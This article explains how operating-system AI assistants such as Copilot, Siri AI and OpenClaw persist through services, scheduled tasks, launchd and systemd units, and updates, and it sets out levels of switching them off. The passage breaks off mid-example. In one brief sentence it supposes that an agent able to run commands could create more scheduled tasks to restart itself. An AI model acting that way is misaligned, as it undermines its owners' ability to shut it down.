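# Switching off AI agents built into operating systems: how they persist, where off-switches fail and how "off" can be verified

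## What is an agent built into an operating system, and what does "off" mean?

An operating-system agent is an AI assistant that comes with an operating system, or that its maker installs deep inside one, and that can take actions as well as answer questions. It may rename files, change a setting, draft an email or send a message. Microsoft's assistant on Windows PCs, Apple's on Macs and iPhones, and Google's on Android phones can each do at least some of this. Turning one off is hard because it consists of several programs, files and accounts that work together, and most switches affect only some of them.

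A chatbot in a browser tab receives only what the user types or uploads, and it has no access to the computer once the tab is closed, though its maker may still store the conversation. An agent built into an operating system, by contrast, has permissions on the computer itself. It can keep working while the user does something else, and parts of it can start before the user opens anything.

### The assistants on sale in late 2026

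The main assistant on Windows 11 is Copilot. In autumn 2025 Microsoft began testing Copilot Actions, which lets Copilot click, type and scroll in other apps on the user's behalf. Windows Central's *Microsoft is adding an 'experimental agentic features' toggle to Windows 11* gives examples such as cropping a set of images or renaming a batch of files while the user does other work.

Copilot does this inside an agent workspace, a separate Windows session that runs alongside the user's and has its own desktop and account. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the setting that allows workspaces was off by default in the preview, and only an administrator could turn it on. Once on, it applied to everyone who used the PC. Agents could then request access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos.

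Instead of clicking, an agent can also reach files, settings or apps through an interface called an agent connector. Windows connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) announced previews of two built-in connectors, for File Explorer and System Settings. Some newer PCs also have a small agent in the Settings app that finds a setting from a plain description and can change it.

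Microsoft went further in September 2026, when it presented Autopilot, which was about to enter a wider private preview. *Introducing new Unified Copilot Desktop App with Home, Code, and Autopilot* (Microsoft, 2026) describes it as an agent that "keeps working even when you're not". *Microsoft shows off new Windows software, revamped for agentic AI* (Herrera, 2026) reported another plan from an event in October, in which Copilot would collect the files for a tax return from all over a laptop without using the cloud. Such features were not yet available, but Microsoft's executives expected them "in the coming months", according to *Microsoft Touts 'Hybrid Intelligence,' Agent Security Push And New AI PCs* (Millward, 2026).

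Apple's equivalent is Siri, which draws on a set of AI features called Apple Intelligence. Apple released a rebuilt version, Siri AI, to the public with iOS 27 on 14 September 2026. When Apple (2026) introduced it in June, it said Siri AI would search a user's messages, emails and photos, draft emails, edit and share pictures, and split a bill through Apple's payment service. Apple planned to offer it on Macs in the European Union but not, at first, on iPhones or iPads there. On Android, Google has been moving users from the older Google Assistant to Gemini, which can place calls, send messages and set alarms through other apps.

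### The parts of one agent

A hypothetical laptop assistant, similar to several of these products, has most of its parts on the laptop and the rest on the vendor's servers.

The visible app is the assistant's icon and window. Behind it is a service (on a Mac, a daemon), a background program that the operating system starts and often restarts automatically. The assistant may also have a scheduled task, an instruction to run a program at a set time or after a set event, such as sign-in. Services and scheduled tasks are different mechanisms, but both let parts of the assistant run without the user launching them.

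The next component is the local model files, which hold the neural network that lets the assistant do some of its work without a connection. They take up a lot of storage, and the device can replace them. Apple warns that Apple Intelligence may temporarily need more storage than stated around a software update, while the device downloads new models and removes old ones.

Permissions and connectors determine what the agent can access. Account credentials let it act in the user's name on the vendor's servers and on services such as mail. These are usually a short-lived access token and a longer-lived refresh token that renews it, so the user does not have to type a password each time. The cloud model runs on the vendor's machines and handles requests that are too demanding for the laptop. The stored data consists of conversations, logs and an index of the user's files, with some on the laptop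 and some on servers.

Siri AI has most of these. Apple says the assistant combines models on the device with others on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for AI requests, which Apple says does not store users' personal data. Its search index works entirely on the device, but its conversation history syncs through iCloud to the user's other Apple products. So a person who deletes something or switches something off on one Mac may be affecting only one of several places where the assistant keeps data.

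### Which part does a switch reach?

An off-switch usually disables one part of an agent, and sometimes two. For example, turning off the Windows setting for agentic features stops agents in the workspace from accessing the six folders. But Microsoft says the setting "has no AI capabilities on its own". It controls the separate account and workspace, not the Copilot app, its sign-in or its cloud model, so turning it off doesn't remove Copilot.

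An agent's window, its running program and the files it leaves behind are separate things, so closing the window may leave the program running and the files on the disk. In the same preview, Microsoft listed a fault that stopped a PC from going to sleep while Copilot had active conversations. Users could fix this by closing those conversations, or by right-clicking Copilot's icon in the system tray and choosing "Quit". Another fault affected some company laptops, where user profiles created for the agent's account stayed on the disk after the conversation had closed or the app had exited. Both were bugs in test software, and Microsoft may well have fixed them since.

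Apple used to offer a broader control. UW–Madison's *Enabling or Disabling Apple Intelligence* (2026), in instructions checked in late August 2026, describes a single switch that turned the features off and removed the models from storage, one device at a time. Dormann (2026), posting the day after iOS 27 was released, reported that the top-level switch was gone, that features switched off earlier had come back on, and that the controls were now under Screen Time, the part of Settings parents use to restrict a child's phone. This is one user's account, but McClure (2026), in *How much storage does Apple Intelligence use on your iPhone?*, also found that disabling Apple Intelligence had become more complicated.

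The new settings offer a choice between Siri AI and "Siri Classic", and separately a list of features to allow or refuse. Dormann did not know whether Siri AI with everything refused is less of an AI than Siri Classic with everything allowed, and could not tell from the settings.

Part of the trouble is that vendors tend to make a switch for each feature, such as help with writing, while the underlying components serve many features. Administrators face the same mismatch. In *Apple Intelligence Management* (2026), a thread on Apple's developer forum, someone asked whether an organisation could allow Apple Intelligence on the device but block it from sending requests to the cloud. An Apple product manager replied that Apple provides no way to do that, although an organisation can turn off individual features.

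### Seven levels of off

"Off" can mean many things, so it helps to name each level. One level depends on a policy, which is a setting that an administrator usually makes and that the operating system enforces over the user's own choice. On Windows, the available policies vary with the edition. The table applies the seven levels one at a time to the laptop assistant described above.

| Level | What happens | What remains |
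|---|---|---|
| Hidden | The user unpins the icon or closes the window | Everything else; the service still runs and a keyboard shortcut may still open the app |
| Stopped | The user quits the app and ends its service | All files, permissions and sign-ins; the service can start again at the next sign-in |
| Disabled | A setting keeps the agent from starting | Program and model files on the disk, ready for use if the setting changes |
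| Removed | The user uninstalls the program and its models | The cloud account and its history; possibly an installation copy in the system, from which the agent can return |
| Barred from return | A policy or similar rule blocks both reinstallation and launch | The cloud account and its history; the same agent on the user's other devices |
| Revoked | The vendor's servers and connected services stop accepting the agent's credentials | The local program and models, which may work offline; data already stored |
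| Erased | The user or the vendor deletes conversations, indexes and logs, on the laptop and on servers | The agent itself, which starts a new history the next time it runs |

The levels from hidden to barred from return run roughly from weak to strong. Revoked and erased are separate from that scale because they concern the account and the data, and a user can reach either one while the program stays untouched on the laptop. For example, a user can delete a year of conversations and still have a working assistant.

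Agents can run on the laptop or in the cloud, so switching them off in one place may not stop them in the other. Uninstalling the app does not affect any agents the vendor runs on its own machines. Microsoft already sells businesses a cloud version, Windows 365 for Agents, which it put into public preview in November 2025. The agent works on a virtual PC in the cloud and needs no workspace on anyone's laptop. If the user instead ends the cloud access but leaves the program in place, an assistant with local models could still read and sort files, as in the tax example that Herrera reported. As vendors move more of the work onto the device, cutting the connection stops less of what an agent does than it did when every request went to a server.

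Vendors' menus and announcements do not follow this scheme. When Microsoft tells users that they can "revoke access at any time", it means an agent's access to resources such as folders on the PC. In the terms used here, revoking that access changes a permission and may leave the agent's cloud access unchanged.

An owner who wants the assistant gone in the everyday sense therefore needs at least four of the seven levels (removed, barred from return, revoked and erased), and none of the switches described above provides all four.

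### Three different aims

Many people looking for an off-switch do not want all that. They have one of three aims, and a control that serves one aim can be useless for another.

The most urgent meaning of "off" is stopping an action in progress. For example, the agent is renaming the wrong folder, and the user wants it to halt before it reaches the next file. Speed is nearly all that matters, and the agent can be available again in an hour. Microsoft's design partly provides for this. Its *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) lists a way for users to monitor agents in the workspace and take over from them. This does not guarantee that the agent will stop in time or leave the files in a usable state.

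An off-switch is durable if it keeps the agent from running later. Quitting the app is not durable, because a service or a scheduled task can start the agent again. A setting may keep the agent off until something changes the setting. Dormann's experience with iOS 27, if it is typical, is an example of an update making such a change.

Removing an assistant does not end all data collection. Much of the telemetry, which is data about the device and its use that software sends to its maker, comes from the operating system and would be sent even with no assistant installed. A user can also keep an assistant and refuse some of the collection. For instance, iOS 27 has a separate opt-in setting for sharing data to improve Apple's models (Miller, 2026, *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*). Leaving that setting off does not turn Siri off. Stopping new collection also does not delete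 the data the vendor already has, so "erased" has to be a separate level.

A home user might have any of these aims, though many probably have the second. Herrera writes that Microsoft received many early complaints about Copilot's constant presence in Windows, which sounds more like irritation than fear of surveillance. Others only want the disk space back, which is the reason McClure gives for disabling Apple Intelligence, and for them removing the model files is enough.

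Administrators are responsible for hundreds or thousands of machines and mainly want to achieve the second aim in a way that employees cannot undo. Microsoft gives them policies that block agent connectors and agent workspaces on a whole device, and event logs of what the connectors did. Administrators may also want something less than switching an agent off completely, like the person on Apple's forum who would have accepted the assistant if it stayed on the device.

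A regulator is more likely to care about data collection and whether a user's refusal had any effect. The position of a switch is weak evidence of either, so the regulator needs to know what the device sent after the user refused and what the vendor kept.

These aims can conflict. A user who wants all of an agent's stored data erased will want that to include its logs. But an administrator trying to find out which files the agent changed last week needs those logs, and a regulator investigating a complaint might need them too.

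## How does an agent start again after it is closed?

Closing an agent ends the running program but does not affect the entries elsewhere on the device that determine whether it runs again. The agent's installer or the maker of the operating system put those entries there. One entry may start the agent at sign-in, another when the computer has been idle for a while, and another a few seconds after the last copy stopped. Any means by which software starts again without the user launching it is a form of persistence.

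"Persistence" is a common term in computer security, where it mostly describes malware. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, defines it as the techniques adversaries use to keep access to a system across restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. Two of its categories cover most of the mechanisms below. "Boot or Logon Autostart Execution" is for programs that run when the computer starts or someone signs in. *Create or Modify System Process* (2020) groups Windows and Linux services with macOS launch daemons and launch agents, because the operating system itself starts all of them.

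Ordinary software uses the same mechanisms. According to the catalogue, launch agents often exist to update programs or to open something at login. Backup programs also need to start by themselves to be useful. So finding an assistant in the list of startup programs explains how it comes back but does not suggest that it is malicious. The catalogue is mainly useful as a list of places to look when removing an assistant.

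### Windows services, and why "End task" can fail

A Windows service can start with the computer, before anyone signs in, and it has no window to close. According to Winhelponline's *Automatic (Trigger Start) and Manual (Trigger Start) Differences*, a service with the Manual startup type starts when another service or an app needs it, while one set to Disabled cannot run at all. Some services also have triggers, such as the arrival of a certain kind of device, as Microsoft's *Service Trigger Events* explains. A service that isn't running may therefore start later without anyone changing a setting.

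Services can also have recovery settings, which let an administrator choose what Windows does after a service's first, second and later failures: restart the service, run another program or restart the computer. Microsoft's *SERVICE_FAILURE_ACTIONSA structure (winsvc.h)*, a reference page for developers, defines a failure as a service terminating without first reporting that it has stopped.

Ending a service's process in Task Manager can be less effective than stopping the service in the Services window. When a user clicks Stop, the service normally shuts down in an orderly way and reports that it has stopped, so Windows does nothing further. "End task" kills the process before it can report anything. Windows counts this as a failure and restarts the service if its recovery settings include a restart.

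Killing a service repeatedly may or may not stop it, depending on its list of recovery actions. Windows counts the service's failures since the computer last booted and works down the list, repeating the last action when the list runs out. If the list is "restart, restart, do nothing", killing the service three times in a row stops it, at least until the next boot or trigger. If the list holds only "restart", the service comes back every time. The count also returns to zero after a set period without failures, so someone who ends the task once a week may get the first action each time. According to Microsoft, developers can also set a flag that makes Windows apply the same recovery actions when a service reports that it has stopped but gives an error code.

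Many services have no recovery actions, so "End task" stops them until something else starts them. Changing the startup type to Disabled is more durable but requires administrator rights.

### Tasks, sign-in entries and copies for new accounts

A scheduled task can restart an agent without the agent keeping a program running all the time. According to Microsoft, a task can start at a set date and time, on a daily or weekly schedule, when the computer boots or goes idle, when a user signs in, or when an event appears in the system log. A task can also start when an installer creates or updates it, so an installer that restores a deleted task can start the program at once. Ending the program leaves the task in place for its next trigger. To prevent the restart, the user has to disable or delete the task, and an agent with permission to run commands may be able to create more tasks.

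Sign-in entries are simpler. An installer adds a line to the "run keys" in the Registry, Windows' database of settings, or puts a shortcut in the Startup folder. Windows then runs the program at sign-in with that user's permissions. These entries do not restart a program that has ended, so quitting it works until the next sign-in. The user can turn most of them off in Task Manager.

Some apps, called provisioned apps, come back when a new user account is created. Windows keeps their packages in the system image and installs them for each new account. Uninstalling a provisioned assistant from the Start menu removes it only for the current account. The next person to get an account on that PC gets the assistant too, unless an administrator removes the provisioned package with a separate command. Updates can also bring back a removed app through a different mechanism.

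Edge and Chrome both have a setting that lets extensions and background apps keep running after the last window closes. Edge also has a feature called Startup boost, which starts some of its processes at sign-in so that the first window opens faster. An assistant that works as a browser extension may therefore still be running when no browser window is open. Users can turn these settings off without removing the browser.

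### The programs behind Windows' own AI features

Copilot+ PCs are Windows computers with a neural processing unit, a chip for running AI models. They come with a set of models, the software that runs them and a layer that fits them to the hardware. Microsoft's *Windows Copilot+ AI components* describes these as part of the operating system, so a user can't remove them by uninstalling a single app.

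Users tend to notice a process called WorkloadsSessionHost because it takes up memory. The laptop maker MSI explains that it belongs to the Windows AI Fabric, which supports Copilot, live captions, image recognition, search by meaning, and Recall, a feature that saves screen snapshots so the user can search past activity. Several copies of the process may stay in memory to keep models ready, and "End task" does not close them. MSI advises resetting Recall, turning off the Click to Do feature, and then using the Services window to set the Windows AI Fabric Service (WSAIFabricSvc) to Disabled and stop it. MSI says that after a restart the processes are typically far fewer or gone, though features that rely on the service may stop working.

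Arneson (2026), however, reported in *WorkloadsSessionHost using 4GB RAM on Copilot+ PC* that the service still started after being set to Disabled in the Registry. Arneson did not use Recall or any other Copilot+ feature, but 14 WorkloadsSessionHost processes took 3 to 4 GB of memory at startup on a fairly new HP laptop. A forum moderator who works for Microsoft as external staff replied that Windows "can re‑enable or bypass disabled services internally" in some cases, and that there was no confirmed way to stop the process reliably. The moderator suggested disabling the neural processing unit to see whether that helped.

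This is weak evidence, since it comes from one user and a moderator who had no diagnostic data and thought the memory use might be a bug. It also doesn't contradict MSI, which describes only what typically happens. Reading the startup type again after a restart would help to explain Arneson's case. If it had changed, something on the PC had re-enabled the service, and if it still read Disabled, the processes had probably started by another route. Until someone checks this on several machines, "disabled" is a fair description of what the setting should do, and a user who cares about the result has reason to check the running processes too.

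Some of the fullest public lists of Windows' AI components come from people who try to remove them. *Remove Windows Ai*, a script by the developer zoicware, targets the AI Fabric service, app packages that Windows marks as "Nonremovable", hidden packages in the store from which Windows repairs and updates itself, Recall's entry among the optional features, and a group of Windows AI scheduled tasks. Tranquil IT's *Remove Windows AI*, a package for administrators that builds on this script, also stops a service named AarSvc (the Agent Activation Runtime) and a process named aihost, and deletes Recall's scheduled tasks and their Registry entries. A given PC may not have every item these tools look for. But the lists show that Windows' AI features use at least services, scheduled tasks and protected packages, so disabling one service deals with only one of the ways they start.

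The script can also persist by creating a scheduled task that checks whether Windows has updated and removes any AI features the update installed.

### launchd and the sealed system volume on a Mac

On macOS a system program called launchd starts nearly all background programs. It reads small configuration files, each of which describes one job. A launch daemon runs for the whole computer and can start before anyone logs in, while a launch agent runs for a user who has logged in. (The name "launch agent" is much older than AI agents and has nothing to do with them.)

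The KeepAlive setting controls what launchd does when the job's program ends. According to Apple's manual page *launchd.plist*, launchd by default starts a job only when something needs it, but if KeepAlive is true, it keeps the job running unconditionally. Because launchd by default starts a job no more than once every ten seconds, a program kept running this way is back within about ten seconds after a user kills it in Activity Monitor.

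Developers can also have launchd restart a job only under certain conditions, such as after a crash, after it exits with an error, after it exits normally, or for as long as a certain file exists. If a job has several conditions, meeting one is enough. This makes it hard to predict what "quit" will do. A job that restarts after errors may stay closed if the user quits it normally, but one that restarts after a normal exit will start again.

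The manual also describes a Disabled setting, which a job's configuration file can contain. However, macOS now records the actual state elsewhere, and a command can override the file, so reading the file is not enough to tell whether a job is off.

Users can delete the configuration files of software they installed themselves. Apple keeps its own configuration files on the system volume, which has been read-only since macOS 10.15 and has carried a cryptographic seal since macOS 11. If a file on the volume changes, the seal no longer matches. A user can get around this only by restarting the Mac into its recovery system and lowering its security settings, which few people should do to get rid of an assistant. Removing the background programs behind Siri is therefore impractical, and users depend on whatever settings Apple provides.

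### Linux services and Android system apps

Most Linux distributions use systemd for the job that launchd does on a Mac. Its configuration files are called units. If a unit contains the line "Restart=always", systemd restarts the program no matter how it ended, unless someone stopped it through systemd.

OpenClaw's *Linux app* includes a systemd unit that restarts OpenClaw, an AI agent that people install themselves, five seconds after it ends. The unit allows at most ten starts in 300 seconds, so someone who kept killing the process would succeed after roughly a minute, but one command to systemd stops it at once. Stopping a unit and disabling it are separate steps. A stopped unit can start again at the next login, and disabling a running unit does not stop it. A user's services normally end when that user logs out, unless an option called lingering is on.

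On Android, an app can be hard to remove because it is part of the system. The phone's manufacturer installs some apps, often including Google's, on a partition that is read-only in normal use. "Force stop" ends such an app and prevents its background work until the user opens it or another app calls it. "Disable" hides its icon and keeps it from running, but the app stays on the partition. The Disable button is unavailable for some system apps. The user cannot fully uninstall the app from Settings, but can remove its updates, which restores the version that came with the phone. A user with a computer and Android's developer tools can remove an app for one user profile, but a factory reset will restore it.

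### What each command does

The table shows how four common commands usually affect each mechanism, though individual programs differ. "Hidden", "stopped", "disabled" and "removed" are the levels of off defined earlier.

| Mechanism | Quit or close the app | End task or force quit | Disable | Uninstall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows service | Hidden; the service keeps running | Stopped, until a recovery action, a trigger or the next boot | Disabled, though Arneson reported an exception | Removed, if the uninstaller also deletes the service entry |
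| Windows scheduled task | Stopped, until the next trigger | Stopped, until the next trigger | Disabled, once the user disables the task itself | Removed, if the uninstaller also deletes the task |
| Run key or Startup folder | Stopped, until the next sign-in | Stopped, until the next sign-in | Disabled | Removed, though a dead entry may remain |
| Provisioned Windows app | Stopped, unless it has background parts | Stopped | Disabled, if a policy for that app exists | Removed for one account; new accounts receive it |
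| Browser background process | Hidden | Stopped, until the browser or the next sign-in starts it | Disabled, through the browser's settings | Removed along with the browser or extension |
| launchd job with KeepAlive | Hidden, if the app and the job are separate programs | Stopped, for about ten seconds at most | Disabled | Removed, if the user also deletes the job's file |
| Apple's own launchd jobs | Hidden | Stopped, until launchd needs them again | Disabled only as far as Apple's settings allow | Not available in normal use |
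| systemd unit with Restart=always | Hidden | Stopped, for the delay in the unit | Disabled at the next start; the running copy needs a stop as well | Removed, if the user also deletes the unit file |
| Android system app | Hidden or stopped | Stopped, until the user or another app opens it | Disabled | Only the updates go; the original version stays |

None of these commands achieves "barred from return", which requires a policy or a similar rule. Most entries in the last column are conditional because an uninstaller removes only what its developer wrote it to remove.

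### OpenClaw after its command-line program is gone

OpenClaw is a good example because its documentation names the entries it creates. Its core is the gateway, which OpenClaw's *Gateway runbook* describes as one always-on process that handles routing, control and connections to chat channels. The user manages the gateway with a command-line program. OpenClaw also has a state directory for configuration, credentials and sessions, a workspace for the agent's files, and an optional desktop app.

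If a user installed OpenClaw with npm, a common installation tool, and removes it the same way, the OpenClaw command stops working unless the computer has another copy. The state directory, the workspace, any desktop app and the entry that starts the gateway all remain. OpenClaw's *Uninstall* gives separate instructions for when the gateway is still running but the command is missing.

The entry that survives depends on the operating system. On a Mac it is a launch agent with the label ai.openclaw.gateway, and on Linux it is a systemd unit named openclaw-gateway.service. On Windows it is a scheduled task named "OpenClaw Gateway", which runs a script without opening a window, and that script runs a second one. If Windows blocks the creation of the task, OpenClaw puts a launcher in the Startup folder instead, where a user who checks only Task Scheduler could miss it.

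Whether the gateway starts again after the computer restarts depends on which files the entry points to. If they were in the package that npm deleted, the next start fails. The entry remains, however, and reinstalling the package later could make it work again. The Mac app keeps its own copy of the software that runs the gateway in the state directory, which npm does not touch, so a service that uses this copy can start normally at the next login. The app also puts its own OpenClaw command in that directory, so on a Mac with the app, npm has removed only one of two commands.

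To finish the removal by hand on a Mac, the user has to unload the launch agent from launchd and then delete its file. If the file remains, launchd can load the agent again at the next login. Deleting only the file leaves the gateway running. On Linux, the user disables and stops the unit, deletes its file and reloads systemd's configuration. On Windows, the user deletes the task and both scripts.

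OpenClaw's own uninstall command is easier, but its prompt preselects only the gateway service. Accepting that default stops the agent from starting but keeps all its data. The user can also select the state, the workspace and the app, or add an option that selects all four. The user then removes the command-line program with the tool that installed it. If the command cannot remove the service, it leaves the state and workspace in place and reports a partial cleanup.

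A user can also stop OpenClaw in two ways without uninstalling it. On a Mac, the ordinary stop command removes the launch agent for the current session only, which is the "stopped" level. The same command with a disable option keeps the gateway from starting again after a reboot.

Quitting the OpenClaw Mac app stops its gateway on some installations but not on others. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway on macOS*, a fresh installation starts and stops the gateway with the app. If the user turns on "Keep OpenClaw running when the app is closed", the gateway becomes a background service, and quitting the app no longer stops it. In OpenClaw's earlier documentation, launchd managed the gateway by default, and some older installations still use a background service.

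When the app runs the gateway itself, it also does some of launchd's work by restarting the gateway after a crash. It waits one second before the first restart, then two, four and eight, and gives up after the fifth rapid failure. The count resets after a minute of normal running. A user may find no startup entry, because the open app does the restarting.

Closing the Linux desktop app's window leaves the app in the system tray, and any desktop sharing the user has approved and set up stays active. Quitting the app ends the sharing but does not stop a gateway that systemd runs separately.

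One machine can hold several gateways. OpenClaw creates a separate service and state directory for each profile, and very old installations may have a service under the project's former name, Clawdbot. Hermes, another user-installed agent, from Nous Research, also creates a separate launch agent or systemd service for each profile. If the gateway runs on another computer, the user has to repeat the removal there. Deleting the state directory removes the credentials stored in it, but their issuers may still accept any other copy.

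OpenClaw's command-line program can search for leftover gateway services, although its documentation calls the results "best effort". A user who deletes the only copy of the program loses this search, which is a practical reason to follow the documented order and remove the service first.

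## Why do removed assistants come back after updates?

Removing an assistant and all its startup entries affects only the copy on the device. A later update can install a new copy, turn on code that was already on the disk, or replace the assistant with a new version that the user's old setting doesn't cover. These cases look the same to the user, but the remedy depends on how the assistant returned.

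### How updates restore an assistant or turn one on

Microsoft releases feature updates, the largest Windows updates, about once a year. A full feature update sets up a new copy of Windows and moves the user's files, settings and programs into it. The new copy has its own provisioned apps. If these include an assistant that the user removed, Windows may reinstall it, which administrators call re-provisioning.

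When an administrator removes a provisioned package, Windows records the removal in the Registry, and later feature updates should skip that package. However, Microsoft acknowledged that on Windows 10 versions 1703 and 1709, removed apps could return after an update if the PC had been offline when they were removed. It fixed the fault in version 1803. The record also applies only to a particular package, so it would not stop an assistant that arrives under a new package name.

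Another product's updater can also install an assistant. Office programs and browsers have their own updaters with permission to install software, so pausing Windows Update does not stop them. Microsoft has delivered Copilot through both its Office apps and the updater of its Edge browser.

Some updates turn on code that is already on the PC. Microsoft often includes a new feature in its monthly updates but leaves it off, then releases a small enablement package that turns it on. Microsoft delivered Windows 11 version 25H2 to PCs running version 24H2 this way. The two versions share the same system files, so the upgrade required only a small download and a restart. A PC may therefore contain a feature's code months before its owner sees any sign of it.

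The vendor can turn on such code with a server-side feature flag, without sending any package. The device periodically contacts the vendor's server and receives a list of features to turn on. Microsoft uses flags to release features gradually, so two PCs with the same updates may show different features, and a feature may appear on a day when nothing was installed. On PCs whose updates an organisation manages, Microsoft holds back some new features until the next annual feature update.

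Vendors can also change a default. Topedia Blog's *In-app browsing in the new Copilot desktop app will be enabled* (2026) reports that Microsoft will turn on web browsing inside the Copilot desktop app from January 2027. Links will then open in Copilot unless an administrator has set the BrowsingEnabled policy to Disabled. Microsoft (2026) had documented that policy by 18 August, so administrators can block the feature before it arrives.

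### Old settings that no longer apply

An opt-out applies to a particular feature, app or package. If the vendor replaces that item, the opt-out may become an orphaned setting, which is still set correctly but no longer controls anything.

Copilot's move to an app in 2024 made obsolete a policy that many administrators relied on. Copilot had started as a sidebar built into Windows, which the policy, named "Turn off Windows Copilot", switched off. In *Changes coming to the Copilot experience for Windows* (2024), Microsoft told organisations that people with work or school accounts would instead reach Copilot through the Microsoft 365 app. Windows 11 received the change in a preview update on 24 September 2024 and a security update on 8 October, and Windows 10 followed in November. The consumer version of Copilot became an ordinary app.

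This change let home users uninstall Copilot from Settings. But the old policy controlled only the sidebar and did not stop the app. Microsoft says this less directly, calling the policy a "legacy" setting that it will soon deprecate and telling administrators to use AppLocker, a Windows feature that controls which apps people can run. An administrator who had set the old policy and missed this advice could find Copilot back on every PC, with the policy still showing as enabled.

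Microsoft recommends an AppLocker rule that covers every version of the package MICROSOFT.COPILOT. The rule prevents the app from being installed or, if it is already installed, from launching, which meets the earlier definition of "barred from return". Microsoft advises setting the rule before installing the Windows update that brings the app. The rule applies only to the consumer app. The version for work accounts has a different package name, Microsoft.MicrosoftOfficeHub, and needs its own rule.

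Microsoft did not carry over at least one more setting in 2026. Some administrators had used a policy to keep the Copilot app out of the screen snapshots that Recall saves. In August, Microsoft (2026) warned that this filter would not apply to the new Copilot app and that administrators would have to set it up again. Until they do, Recall could save images of Copilot conversations that the organisation meant to exclude.

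Microsoft plans a similar change for Edge. According to an April roadmap entry (Microsoft, 2026), the policies for Edge's extensions and sidebar will stop affecting Copilot Chat, and a separate policy will control its icon instead. An organisation that hid Copilot Chat by blocking the sidebar will need to set the new policy to keep it hidden.

Microsoft announced these changes in channels for administrators, so a home user who had copied a Registry setting from a website would probably have learned of them only when Copilot reappeared.

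### Automatic installation of the Microsoft 365 Copilot app

Until autumn 2026, Microsoft had two Copilot apps for Windows. Microsoft Copilot was for personal accounts, and Microsoft 365 Copilot was for work and school accounts. The second app was originally called Office, then Microsoft 365, and some people got it when an update renamed the app they already had.

Other users got Copilot through their Office programs. Microsoft (2025) told administrators on 12 September 2025 that it would automatically install Microsoft 365 Copilot on Windows PCs with the Microsoft 365 desktop apps, such as Word and Excel. It revised the notice five times over the next nine months, and the table lists the main changes.

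| Date of notice | What Microsoft announced |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | Installation would run from early October to mid-November 2025 |
| 19 November 2025 | Microsoft moved installation to early and mid-December 2025 |
| 16 March 2026 | Microsoft had temporarily turned off automatic installation; existing copies would stay |
| 2 June 2026 | Microsoft would resume in early June and finish by the end of the month |
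| 15 June 2026 | Microsoft moved the resumption to mid-June, with completion by mid-July |

The first rollout reached some PCs later than these dates suggest. Automatic installation required version 2511 of the Microsoft 365 apps. Microsoft released that version to organisations on its Current Channel in early December 2025 and to those on its Monthly Enterprise Channel in January 2026. Once a PC had it, the Copilot app could take up to seven more days to appear.

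Microsoft did not explain the March pause in its notices, but its documentation attributes it to a technical issue. Windows Latest's *Microsoft says it won't auto-install Microsoft 365 Copilot app on Windows 11* (2026) suggested that public anger was the likely reason. Neowin's *Microsoft resumes forced Copilot app installation on some Windows PCs* reported the restart on commercial PCs. Resuming after three months fits Microsoft's explanation somewhat better, but it doesn't rule out public anger.

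Microsoft says it installed the app to make Copilot easier to find and get people to use it more. That explains why the app was installed by default, without any action from the user. The app was already in the Microsoft Store, so Microsoft could have left it there if it had only wanted to make it available.

#### Who could refuse it

Administrators could opt out for their organisation by clearing a check box in the Microsoft 365 Apps admin center, under Customization > Device Configuration > Modern Apps settings. Microsoft warns them not to confuse this site with the Microsoft 365 admin center.

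Windows Latest (2026) explained that an organisation can turn off Copilot inside Office by disabling the "connected experiences" that analyse documents, and still receive the Copilot app. That setting limits what Office can do with a document but does not control the installer.

Employees could not opt out before the app was installed, but they could uninstall it afterwards. Home users' position is less clear. Tom's Hardware warned in *Microsoft will force install the Copilot AI app for users* that most of them would have no way to refuse, but Microsoft's documentation describes automatic installation only for PCs with *commercial* Microsoft 365 apps. By that description, a family subscription should not have triggered the installation.

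Microsoft exempted customers in the European Economic Area (EEA: the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) from automatic installation. The exemption depends on where the organisation is registered with Microsoft, not where the device is, so according to Microsoft a US company's laptop in France was still eligible. EEA organisations could still install the app themselves. Microsoft also left out PCs on the Semi-Annual Enterprise Channel, which receive new Office features less often.

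#### Does it return after a user uninstalls it?

Microsoft says that the app installs automatically only once, and that anyone who uninstalls it has to take action to get it back. Microsoft published this before automatic installation resumed in June. If the rule still held then, people who had removed the app in January should not have received it again in the summer.

For most people affected by automatic installation, the app was new to the PC, which makes this a weaker example of a returning assistant than it first seems. But a user who had uninstalled the consumer Copilot app and then found Microsoft 365 Copilot in the Start menu would reasonably think that Copilot had come back. The two apps had separate packages and installers, so removing one did not block the other.

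A shared PC can add to the confusion because the automatic installer provisions the app for every user, including those who never had it.

### What the removal policy of April 2026 does

Microsoft's security update of 14 April 2026 gave administrators a policy named RemoveMicrosoftCopilotApp, which Microsoft announced on 23 April in *New IT admin policy* (2026). Windows Latest's *Windows 11 now lets you remove Microsoft Copilot app with Group Policy* (2026) reports that the policy appears in the Group Policy editor, among the Windows AI settings, as "Remove Microsoft Copilot app".

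The policy does less than its name suggests. In Microsoft's reference page for administrators, it uninstalls Copilot only if three conditions are all true:

- The PC has both Microsoft Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot.
- The user did not install Microsoft Copilot.
- Nobody has launched Microsoft Copilot in the last 28 days.

Even then, users can reinstall the app. In terms of the levels of off, the policy can achieve "removed" but not "barred from return".

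The waiting period is 28 days, according to Microsoft's reference page and its April notice. Neowin's *Microsoft's Group Policy to remove Copilot in Windows 11* gave the same figure when the policy was still in a test version of Windows. Office Watch's *Windows 11 Can Now Uninstall Copilot* incorrectly gave 14 days and attributed that figure to Microsoft's documentation.

Reports also differed on which app the policy affects. ChannelNews' *Microsoft Gives Windows 11 Users A Cleaner Way To Remove Copilot* suggested that the new controls might also apply to Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Microsoft's page, the policy uninstalls only the consumer app, Microsoft Copilot. It works only on PCs that also have Microsoft 365 Copilot, which it leaves installed.

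These conditions reflect Microsoft's aim of leaving each PC with a single Copilot app and removing the extra one "in a non-disruptive way". The policy therefore removes a duplicate that nobody uses. It was not meant for organisations that want no Copilot at all, and they could easily defeat it by accident. If administrators remove Microsoft 365 Copilot first, the PC no longer has both apps, so the policy leaves the consumer app in place. The AppLocker rule has no such conditions.

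#### How one launch resets the wait

Suppose an administrator turns on the policy on 1 June 2026. The PC has both apps, and the user did not install Copilot and last opened it on 20 May. The policy can remove the app from about 17 June, 28 days after the user last opened it.

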